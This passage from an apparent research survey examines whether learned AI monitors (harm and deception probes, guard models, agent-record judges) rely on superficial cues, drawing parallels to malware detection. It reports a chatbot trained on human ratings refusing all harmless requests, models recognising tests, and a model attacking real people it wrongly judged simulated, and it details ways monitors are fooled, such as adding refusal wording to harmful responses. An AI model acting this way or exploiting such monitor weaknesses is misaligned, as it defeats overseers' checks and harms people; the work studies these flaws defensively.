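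This does not undo the benefit that Koh and colleagues found. Their test changes the background but not the bird's head, so a leak from the head does no harm there. It would matter if the head were hidden or if someone wanted to correct the model's estimate of the wing colour. The danger of a leak depends on whether the leaked cue will become unreliable when the classifier is in use.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage. The researchers gave each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, which made the labels meaningless, and retrained the model. With ten classes, a model that depended on the concepts' meaning should then have been right only 10% of the time, so a higher score indicates a leak. One existing type of model leaked strongly in this test, and the new type showed no sign of leakage.

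Ordinary code that copies a file path from a sandbox record does not learn from labels, so it cannot leak in this way, although the path itself may contain a shortcut. The risk of leakage is greater when a trained model measures the features, as in compositional preference models.

### Adversaries

Malware writers deliberately change their programs to fool classifiers, whereas nobody chose the differences between the old and new groups in the tabular tasks for that purpose. An attacker who discovers the shortcut in the malware example can remove it from every malicious program. The free classifier then catches none of them, though it still labels 98% of benign programs correctly. The restricted classifier still catches 90% of the malicious programs.

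An attacker can make a shortcut wrong every time, while an ordinary shift in this example at worst turns it into noise. Restriction can therefore help against an attacker even where it gained nothing before. With two core features, the free classifier misses every malicious program on which they disagree, because the shortcut always indicates "benign". It catches 81% of malicious programs, while a classifier restricted to the core features, which guesses when they disagree, catches 90%.

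Nastl and Hardt's results do not carry over directly to security. In theory, causal features are best when changes can be arbitrarily large, but the groups in their study did not differ enough for that to matter. An attacker looks for the worst case and will change any feature that is easy to change. The important property of a feature is then how hard it is to change without ruining the attack, which is different from whether it is causal.

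In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied conserved features in detectors of malicious PDF files. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. Many malicious PDFs, for example, need an entry that runs JavaScript when someone opens the file. A missing author name can also be a sign of malware, but only because attackers did not bother to add one.

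One detector, SL2013, used 6,087 features, each recording whether a certain path existed in the file's internal structure. The researchers developed an automatic procedure that identified eight as conserved. An ordinary statistical method, set to keep the eight most useful features, found only three of the conserved ones. Conserved features may also be common in harmless files, so training data alone is not enough to identify them.

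The main attack, EvadeML, repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF until the detector labels it benign, and uses a sandbox to check that the file still behaves maliciously. The original SL2013 withstood the attack on only 16% of the test files, while a version restricted to the eight conserved features withstood it on all of them.

However, the restricted version was not practical. With a threshold that flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones. Other attacks also got past it, including one that placed the JavaScript in parts of the file that the detector did not check.

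The researchers had more success when they kept all the features and used their knowledge during training. They simulated an attacker who changes a file's features to make it look benign, added the altered examples to the training data, labeled as malware, and repeated the process. In one version the simulated attacker could change any feature, and in others it could not change certain features. The table shows, for SL2013 and its successor Hidost, the percentage of malicious files for which EvadeML failed.

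| Detector | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2 |
| Simulated attacker can change everything | 62 | 70 |
| Conserved features fixed | 87 | 100 |
| Only JavaScript features fixed | 100 | 53 |
| Retrained on EvadeML itself | 96 | 98 |

Tong and colleagues think an expert would naturally choose the JavaScript features. These were enough for SL2013 but not for Hidost, where the automatic procedure found other features that mattered.

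Retraining detectors on EvadeML protected them well against that attack but little against some others. MalGAN adds harmless-looking features to malware, and most of the retrained detectors missed every file it modified. Detectors trained with fixed conserved features caught all of them.

A third detector, PDFRate, shows that detectors with expert-chosen features can also be easy to evade. People defined all its features by hand, including file size and keyword counts, yet it withstood EvadeML for only 2% of files. When the researchers kept the same features but recorded only whether each was zero, that share rose to 100%. An attacker could no longer gain anything by changing a count from three to thirty.

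Even this version had a weakness in its extractor, the software that measured the features. A PDF can contain names written in a numerical code, which the extractor did not decode, so an attacker could hide the word "JavaScript" without breaking the script. A classifier restricted to the conserved features caught none of these disguised files, while one that used all the features, and had been trained with the conserved ones fixed, caught 98%.

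How well training on simulated attacks works depends on how realistic the simulated attacker is. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that malware detectors retrained on simulated changes to their features were still not very robust against attacks that modified the actual programs.

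## Do learned monitors of AI systems rely on superficial cues?

Several learned monitors rely on superficial cues, including probes that respond to the phrasing of their training data and guard models that classify a response as safe because it is worded like a refusal. Often the cause is that the harmful and harmless training examples came from different sources, which is also behind many shortcuts in malware detection. Monitors trained on more varied examples have usually done better, although few experiments isolate variety as the cause.

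### Probes for harmful prompts

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the activations at the last token of a prompt to label the prompt harmful or harmless. They trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they paired Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, with either of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models, in percent.

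| Test data | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99.2–100 | 98.8–99.4 |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79.2–87.6 | 89.0–95.2 |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 10.5–30.5 | 0–7.5 |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 12.1–43.4 | 0.4–15.2 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share of prompts it caught. One Gemma probe had 99.4% accuracy on familiar data but caught none of the HarmBench prompts. On Dolly, the probes wrongly flagged about 5% to 21% of prompts as harmful.

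These results depend on each probe's threshold. The Gemma probe scored every HarmBench prompt below its threshold, but it also scored 89.8% of the harmless Dolly prompts below it. Its AUC would be 0.90 if the harmful prompts all scored higher than those Dolly prompts, and zero if they all scored lower. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a useful probe with a badly placed threshold from a useless one.

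To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. These classifiers reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, with most above 95%. The harmful and harmless datasets therefore differ in vocabulary, but this does not prove that the probes relied on that difference.

An experiment on three of the models gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful (an accuracy of 8% to 37%).

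The paper is unclear about which label it counts as correct for the harmless rewrites. It predicts that a probe that understood harm would do much worse on them, which would be true only if "harmful" were still the correct label. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original phrasing, and accuracy recovered. But the paper's interpretation of that result shows that it counted "harmless" as correct. The table shows results on AdvBench for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

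| Model | Original harmful prompts | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on "instructional patterns", meaning the structure and phrasing of a request. But the probes had also labelled most unfamiliar harmful prompts harmless, so their recovery on the paraphrases may only mean that they label anything unlike the harmful training set as harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would show whether the probes could still detect them.

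Individual words also affected the probes' results. The XSTest prompt set includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

Probing an earlier layer or using a small neural network as the probe did not solve the problem. When asked whether prompts were harmful, three of the language models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, but their activations at the end of an ordinary prompt may not encode this judgement in a form that a probe can learn from a few hundred examples.

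The study covers only prompts, not outputs. Its training data made shortcuts likely because all the examples with a given label came from one source, so a dataset's style predicts the label as well as harmfulness does. Arp and colleagues deliberately created the same problem in their Android malware detector.

### Variety and matched examples

Google DeepMind's dense probes, which use all of a model's activations at a layer, generalised well to unfamiliar data. More varied training data could explain the difference, because a probe cannot rely on one dataset's phrasing if harmful prompts come in many styles. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) also emphasises the range of the training data. But comparing separate studies cannot establish the cause.

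Another remedy is to have both classes share the misleading cue. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, which contain the same alarming words. On prompt types left out of training, probes on four models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. The activations therefore contained information about harm beyond the words.

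The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a different collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Even with matched training data, the probes partly detected whether a prompt sounded harmful.

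Tsatsos also found that thresholds did not carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This failure of thresholds to carry over could also explain some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed.

Changing the model can also create this problem. Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to versions of the four models that DeepSeek had trained further on another model's reasoning. AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.04, but the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but harmless prompts.

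### Probes for deception

Some probes are meant to detect harmful outputs, such as lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) recounts that they then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived spontaneously, for example about insider trading. This test matters because a probe could use the instruction to deceive as a shortcut. The instruction accompanies every deceptive training example but will usually be absent when a deployed model lies.

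*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested those probes on honest text that shares surface features with deception. In these examples, the model was sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, or recited or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often had high false-positive rates, which suggests that they respond more to falsehood or framing than to an intent to deceive. However, a developer who wants to find every false statement, whatever its purpose, would count some of these false positives as correct detections.

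Deception may also be too varied for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes for different types of deception could give unrelated or even opposed scores in the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. A probe could therefore miss a type of deception absent from its training data even if it relied on no misleading cue.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words, but its results depend heavily on the threshold. In one test, a model answered multiple-choice questions with access to an answer key, then had to say whether it would have given the same answer without it. On two small models, two kinds of probe had false-positive rates between 20% and 97%. Two other kinds caught at most 42% of the lies on any model when the record left out the model's earlier reasoning. Including the reasoning raised the AUC in every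 case.

Real examples of misbehaviour are scarce, so researchers often train probes on text that the monitored model did not write. The probes could use the style of that text as a shortcut. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on synthetic reasoning about dilemmas and tested them on 35 cases of the monitored model's own reasoning. The probes could not predict the model's decision before the reasoning began and detected it only as it took shape, so a cue in the prompt cannot explain their success. However, the writer of the synthetic text had received excerpts of the model's real reasoning as examples, which made the two styles more alike.

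### Guard models and refusals

Guard models that judge responses can learn to use refusal as a shortcut for "harmless". Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two public training sets. One contained 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them were labeled "harmless". In the other, fewer than 1% of refusals were labeled "harmful".

The imbalance arises because people often build such datasets by collecting harmless responses from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful responses from models that comply. Refusal wording then predicts the label almost perfectly, although a real response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

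Feng and colleagues tested nine guards by adding refusal wording to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. This often changed the verdict to harmless, most of all in guards trained on the two unbalanced sets. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. Adding other sentences affected the most vulnerable guards much less.

Two guards trained on Aegis2, a more varied dataset, or on data derived from it were much less affected. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a risk or offer other help instead of only refusing. A guard that learns from these examples cannot rely on refusal wording alone to identify safe responses. The guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the added responses caused the difference.

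The guards' reliance on the shortcut could be partly separated from their ability to recognise refusals. In seven of the guards, the researchers switched off a small share of the internal components, chosen for their association with the shortcut. On one benchmark, the average failure rate fell by 79%, while accuracy on unedited responses stayed about the same and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals.

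### From chat to agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email program, so a record of its work looks very different from a chat. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested three chat guards on ATBench, a collection of long agent records, and all three had an F1 below 10%.

The researchers then took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them in other formats. A case could appear as a prompt, a response, a longer conversation, the record of one agent or the record of several agents working together. They then trained the smallest version of Qwen3Guard further on this data.

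Part of the training was contrastive. It rewarded the guard for representing different versions of the same case similarly:

loss = −log( exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) )

Here s₊ is the similarity between two versions of one case, the sum covers that pair and the comparisons with other cases, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ is 0.5 and the similarity to each of two other cases is 0.1, raising s₊ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 1.10 to 0.34. The guard can raise s₊ by ignoring the format, much as Kaya and colleagues' malware detectors could by ignoring differences between machines.

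Another term in the loss penalised unjustified confidence. The table shows F1 (%) on ATBench and on two benchmarks that require the guard to apply a written policy.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary training on the new data | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| With contrastive training | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 |
| With confidence term as well (UniGuard) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

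Ordinary training on the new data produced about two thirds of the improvement on ATBench. F1 on eight tests of prompts and responses fell by 0.35 points on average, so the guard kept its original abilities.

This is better evidence for varied training than a comparison of unrelated guards, because each version started from the same model. However, the new data included agent records, which were among the most useful formats for generalisation. The results therefore support training on examples that resemble the intended use, but do not show that any variety would help. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard can handle entirely new tools, policies or kinds of harm.

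A low F1 score does not prove that the original guard relied on a superficial cue, or even that it ranked agent records badly. Sadhu and colleagues, for example, found that Qwen3Guard ranked regulatory cases well but classified them poorly at its built-in threshold.

A guard can also get a high F1 score without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. If half of the records are unsafe, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7%. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), flagging every step of a set of agent records produced an F1 of 83.6%. False-positive rates would show how much of UniGuard's improvement came from telling safe and unsafe records apart.

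### Sandbox artefacts and signs of a test

Kaya and colleagues' malware detectors could associate a Chinese web browser with malware because one sandbox had it installed. Records of AI agent tests can contain similar traces, such as characteristic tool names or tags. A monitor trained on those records might learn to detect these traces instead of harmful behaviour.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger looked for superficial cues in agent benchmarks. In LinuxArena, where agents work on running software, attacks used shorter commands on average than honest work, and command length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.91. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey instructions planted in outside content. In records based on it, a special tag surrounds the planted text. This tag appeared in the history of all 352 unsafe steps, but also in the history of 37% of the safe ones.

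Tool names were another cue. Predicting each step's label from the usual label for steps using the same tool gave an F1 of 90.1% when the training and test data covered the same domains, but 49.5% on a domain left out of training.

A cue may predict the labels without influencing a monitor, so the researchers also checked whether monitors' decisions correlated with a cue and whether editing the cue changed those decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a prompted judge, blocked 74% of safe steps with the AgentDojo tag and 0.4% of those without it. The researchers then edited 64 steps that had the tag, half of them safe, and measured how much each judge's block rate changed.

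| Edit | Haiku 4.5, safe steps | Haiku 4.5, all steps | GPT-5.6 Luna, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag renamed to mark content as untrusted | −16.7 points | −8.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Tool names replaced with codes | +22.9 points | +11.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Only the formatting changed | −3.1 points | −1.6 points | +1.0 points |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in all versions, so the edits affected only its false alarms. The edits hardly affected Luna, and TS-Guard, a guard model for tool use, changed its decision on three of the 64 steps when the researchers renamed the tag. The edits may have changed the meaning slightly, because the new tag marked the content more clearly as untrusted, and a meaningless tool name can be a reason for caution. Haiku was following instructions and had not trained on these records for the task. The experiment shows that a benchmark's format can affect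 a monitor, but not that a monitor learned the cue from the benchmark.

The test setting can also change the behaviour of the system being tested. Malware that detects a sandbox often stops running early, and AI models increasingly recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

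A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. In 43% of its audit transcripts for the model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company's system card, the source of the 43% figure, for offering little estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

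A model's remarks about being tested could become a shortcut for a monitor if the harmful and harmless training transcripts came from different settings. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a monitor on 500 harmful transcripts from tests and 500 harmless ones from ordinary use. Remarks about a possible test appear in 96% of the harmful transcripts and 5% of the harmless ones. A monitor that flagged only those remarks would be right 95.5% of the time in training, but it would miss harm whenever the model treated the situation as real and made no such remark. Taking the harmless transcripts from tests as well would make the remarks about equally common in both groups and largely remove the shortcut.

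A monitor that learned the opposite association, treating talk of simulation as a sign of safety, would be dangerous too, because a model can be wrong about whether it is in a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Such a monitor could miss an attack like this one.

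It is not yet known whether trained monitors rely on either association. Researchers could study this by adding remarks about testing to some transcripts, deleting them from others, and counting how many verdicts change. Unrelated edits of the same length would serve as a control.

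## Do criteria chosen by experts make judgements of AI outputs more robust?

Experts can rarely name the parts of a harmful text as malware analysts name API calls, but they can name criteria, such as whether an answer contains judgmental language, and have a language model measure them. In several tests, systems built this way were more robust than ones that learned directly from labelled examples. However, much of the advantage may come from the language model that measures the criteria or from the small number of weights. Few of the tests show how the systems treat both harmful and harmless examples of an unfamiliar kind.

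### What an expert can name

To encrypt someone's files, ransomware has to open them, read them and write to the disk. The API calls that do this are part of the harmful act, even though backup software makes many of the same calls.

A list of words would miss some harmful requests and flag some innocent ones. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, built a test called TwinSafety from pairs of similar sentences, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, a person asks where to find either cocaine or its chemical formula and properties. In another, a person asks how to kill everyone with only knives, either in a video game or in a village. A harmful sentence also doesn't have to contain any particular word, since someone could ask for cocaine in slang.

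An AI agent's tool calls are closer to the malware case, because an agent that leaks a password has to put it in a message, a file or a web request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model, describes a red-teaming competition in which the organisers plant secrets such as database credentials in an agent's environment and invite people to extract them. For attacks that aim at harmful text, a language model grades the agent's response against a rubric, but for leaks the scoring checks for the exact text of the secret, so a made-up password that looks real scores nothing.

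An exact match could still miss a secret that the agent had encoded first. Many tool calls are also harmful only in some contexts. Emailing a customer list to the sales manager is ordinary work, but emailing it to a stranger is a leak, so a useful feature would have to check the recipient against the agent's task.

### Compositional preference models

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison of named criteria and learned features concerns helpfulness, not safety. Go and colleagues built compositional preference models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. They chose 13 features, including factuality, readability, sufficient detail and attention to the user's context, and added the length of the answer. A prompted language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 on each of the 13. The researchers put all 14 features on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation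 of 1, and combined them by logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)))

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two answers' values for feature i, and λᵢ is a weight fitted to people's choices. In one fitted model, the weight for attention to context was 0.420. If answer A is one standard deviation better on this feature and equal on all others, the formula gives a 60% chance that people prefer it.

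For comparison, the researchers trained Flan-T5-XL, a language model with three billion parameters, as a standard preference model, which learns to give each answer a single score. One version of the compositional model used Flan-T5-XL without further training to rate the features, and another used GPT-3.5. The training data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, a collection of answers to questions posted online.

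The first test used two copies of each model, trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. One copy selected the highest-scoring of up to 256 answers to a prompt, and the other copy then scored the selected answer. As the number of answers grew, the two standard copies diverged much more than the two compositional ones. The compositional copies were already consistent when trained on more than about 500 comparisons. This shows that the compositional model depends less on its particular training sample, but it does not rule out shortcuts, because two copies that had both learned to prefer long answers would also agree.

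The second test measured overoptimization. Picking the answer with the highest score tends to favour answers that the scoring model overrates, and this effect grows with the number of answers. Go and colleagues used a separate preference model's scores as the truth, and labelled the training data with that model. They then checked whether the true score kept rising with the trained model's score as they selected from more answers. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rose together.

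In the third test, they used each model to pick the best of 16 answers, then compared that answer with one chosen at random from the same 16. Claude 2, which had not rated any features, judged which was better. If a model picked no better than chance, its answer would win about half the time.

| Model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
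| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The overoptimization test is the most relevant to monitors, because an attacker also searches for inputs that exploit a classifier's mistakes. The GPT-3.5 version had an easier test than the others, since the researchers could only afford to select from up to 16 answers with it. With Flan-T5, the compositional model had a clearly higher win rate on HH-RLHF. On SHP, the difference of 0.016 is smaller than the standard error of either win rate.

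### Few weights or good features?

Training the compositional model adjusts only 14 parameters, compared with billions for a standard model. A model with so few parameters can learn little that is specific to one training sample, whatever its features are. The two copies might therefore have agreed even if the 14 features had been picked at random.

Go and colleagues did not try random features, but they did vary the number of features for the Flan-T5 version on HH-RLHF:

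| Features | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.715 |
| 6 | 0.754 |
| 10 | 0.735 |
| 14 | 0.742 |

A version that scored answers only on helpfulness had a win rate 0.119 higher than the standard model's, which is over three quarters of the full model's advantage. The other 13 features added 0.035, only slightly more than the standard error of either win rate. With a single feature, the size of its weight doesn't affect which answer ranks first, so people's recorded preferences contributed almost nothing to the helpfulness-only version. Most of the improvement apparently came from what Flan-T5 had already learned about helpful answers.

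The researchers suggest that the standard model may have had too little data. Another result in the paper supports this. A standard preference model built on a different language model and trained on a much larger dataset had a win rate of 0.829 on HH-RLHF, higher than that of either compositional model.

The weights are also a poor guide to what people value. When GPT-3.5 rated the features instead of Flan-T5, the weight on attention to context fell from 0.420 to 0.043, and the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.037 to 0.246. Many of the features overlap, so weight can shift from one to another without changing the regression's predictions much. The exact wording of the questions seems to matter less. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased them, the win rate was 0.717, which is not significantly different from the original 0.742.

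Two further experiments would help isolate the value of expert choice. Researchers could use the same formula with 14 arbitrary questions, or train a standard model by adjusting only 14 weights on top of frozen activations.

### Expert rules

Kang and Li's R²-Guard applies expert knowledge to the relationships between categories of harm. Existing guard models first estimate the probability that a text belongs to each category, such as self-harm or violence, and that it is unsafe overall. People write rules that connect these estimates, for example that instructions for self-harm are a form of self-harm and that self-harm is unsafe.

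The system considers every combination of true and false for the categories and the overall verdict. It gives each combination a value:

value = product of the estimated probabilities × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it obeys)

The final probability that the text is unsafe is the total value of the combinations with an unsafe verdict, divided by the total value of all combinations. In an invented example, the guard models estimate a probability of 0.8 for self-harm and 0.4 for unsafe. The only rule is that self-harm is unsafe, with a weight of 2.

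| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Obeys the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| No | No | 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The two unsafe combinations have a total value of 2.95 out of 4.32, so the rule raises the probability that the text is unsafe from 0.40 to 0.68.

Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with a simpler system that used the same guard models but took the highest category score. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1.

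| System | ToxicChat | XSTest | TwinSafety | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, a single guard model | 0.698 | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.772 |
| Highest category score | 0.882 | 0.810 | 0.653 | 0.816 |
| Expert rules | 0.903 | 0.878 | 0.758 | 0.869 |

The rules helped most on TwinSafety and XSTest, where harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words. This is good evidence that combining the scores with the rules works better than taking the highest score. Comparing the rules with a combination learned from labelled examples would show whether the experts' knowledge was necessary.

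Kang and Li fitted the rules' weights to randomly generated category scores, labelling a case unsafe if any score was above 0.5. This worked about as well as fitting them to real examples. Weights fitted this way cannot reflect the phrasing of a dataset, but the guard models that produce the real scores were trained on text. If one of them gives a harmless sentence a high self-harm score because of a single word, the rule passes the mistake on.

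R²-Guard also caught more harmful prompts after attacks added text to get them past a guard, 98.7% on average compared with 74.7% for the highest category score. The test included only harmful prompts, so it does not show how often R²-Guard would flag harmless ones. R²-Guard also caught more of the unaltered prompts, 100% compared with 88.3%, so part of its advantage may come from giving higher scores in general.

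### Lists of harms

In SafetyAnalyst, a language model lists the possible harms and benefits of answering a prompt. Li and colleagues report that it has an average F1 of 81.2% on public benchmarks, compared with 71.7% for WildGuard, a guard model that learned directly from labelled text. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Each benchmark is weighted by its number of prompts, and 88% of the prompts come from two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, on which a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 100%.

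Only one benchmark, WildGuardTest, also contains harmless prompts, and WildGuard did better than SafetyAnalyst on it. WildGuard's F1 was 91.7% on ordinary prompts and 85.5% on prompts written to deceive a guard, while SafetyAnalyst's was 90.9% and 79.6%. WildGuard may have had an advantage, since the same researchers created the guard and the benchmark.

Li and colleagues also asked people whether the features were accurate. People who gave a definite answer rated the harmful effects on SafetyAnalyst's lists as plausible only 54.4% of the time. They agreed more often with its labels for how likely an effect was (73.4%) and how severe (70.0%).

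A classifier can work well with such features if they carry information that their names do not suggest. SafetyAnalyst listed an average of 15.0 affected people or groups for harmful prompts and 9.9 for harmless ones. Its score adds up the effects on all of them, so a longer list can raise the score even if many of the harms are implausible. The language model may recognise a prompt as harmful and then write a longer list, which would resemble the leakage in concept bottleneck models.

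The researchers tested which features mattered by shuffling each feature's values among prompts. On a dataset like the one used to fit the weights, shuffling the likelihoods lowered F1 from 88.8% to 76.6%. Shuffling the severity or immediacy of effects made no meaningful difference, though an expert would probably consider severity essential.

### Rules for training a chatbot

Written criteria can avoid a shortcut that a chatbot learns when it is trained on human ratings. Mu and colleagues compared OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which score a chatbot's replies during training, with a reward model trained on people's ratings of replies. In the first attempt with human ratings, the chatbot learned to refuse every harmless request in the evaluation set. The ratings included too few examples of bad refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing could be wrong. Under the written rules, a refusal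 ranks low if the request is harmless.

The researchers corrected the human data before the main comparison. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each chatbot answered, as classified by GPT-4, and the percentage of its replies to unsafe prompts from real users that the guard model Llama Guard 2 classified as safe.

| Training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe replies to unsafe prompts |
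|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| Human ratings | 95.5 | 98.8 |
| Written rules | 99.5 | 95.2 |

With the rules, the chatbot refused fewer harmless prompts that contained alarming words, but it gave more unsafe replies. It refused more harmless requests when the language models checking the rules were smaller.

### Newer designs

Several guards from 2026 measure criteria separately from making decisions based on them. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes models that give confidence scores for named risks and leave the decision to a separate policy, which a developer can change without retraining. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) applies a similar idea to images by turning written safety rules into executable logic and checking each basic statement against the image. It reports higher accuracy on complex rules and less bias from the image or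 the rule's wording.

*PL-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that also checks for needless refusals. In one example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refuses. The guard assigns high probabilities to two named statements, that the chatbot refused and that the request only sounds dangerous. Its rules combine these into a probability of 0.539 that the refusal was a mistake. This is just above the 0.5 threshold, so the guard recommends answering. If that recommendation had been wrong, a developer could have checked whether the measured probabilities, the rules or the threshold caused the error.

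This makes errors easier to find and correct, but the rules still depend on a neural network to recognise that "blow up" is harmless here.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text can also use expert-chosen features. Stylometric features measure aspects of writing style, such as average sentence length, punctuation and range of vocabulary. A fine-tuned detector instead learns from the words themselves.

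AI-written text need not have any particular style, so stylometric features are not tied to the label in the way that some API calls are tied to an attack. Suppose the AI-written training texts are formal essays and the human ones are casual posts. A detector could learn to recognise formality from sentence length just as easily as from vocabulary, and a user could defeat it by asking the AI for short sentences. To compare expert-chosen and learned features fairly, researchers would train a detector on each using the same texts, then test both on a new genre, a new AI model and paraphrased text.

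### Expert knowledge in the training data

Experts can also use their knowledge to choose a classifier's training examples and let it learn its own features. HaloGuard, which classifies prompts before they reach a chatbot, is an example. Its developers started with written policies that divide harmful and harmless requests into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Entries for harmful subcategories list words that might appear in both harmful and legitimate requests, and the legitimate uses that a classifier would most easily mistake for harmful ones. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include analysing a fire investigator's report.

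A language model then wrote harmful prompts and harmless counterparts on the same topic. The counterparts keep as much of the sensitive vocabulary as possible but have a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or journalistic work. The report calls these paired counterfactuals.

The pairs make individual words less informative. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training prompts containing "accelerant" are harmful, or 90%. Adding a harmless counterpart for each of the 900 lowers this to 900 in 1,900, or 47%. The guard then has to use something else to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, ideally the purpose of the request.

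The developers treated other possible shortcuts the same way. They put both harmful and harmless prompts into role-play stories, code blocks and other disguises. They also translated both kinds into other languages, because an early version with translations of only the harmful prompts had flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

The final dataset has about 1.26 million prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The developers trained two guards, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The table compares their F1 (%) with the best result of any other guard in the report.

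| Benchmark | HaloGuard, 0.8 billion | HaloGuard, 4 billion | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|---|
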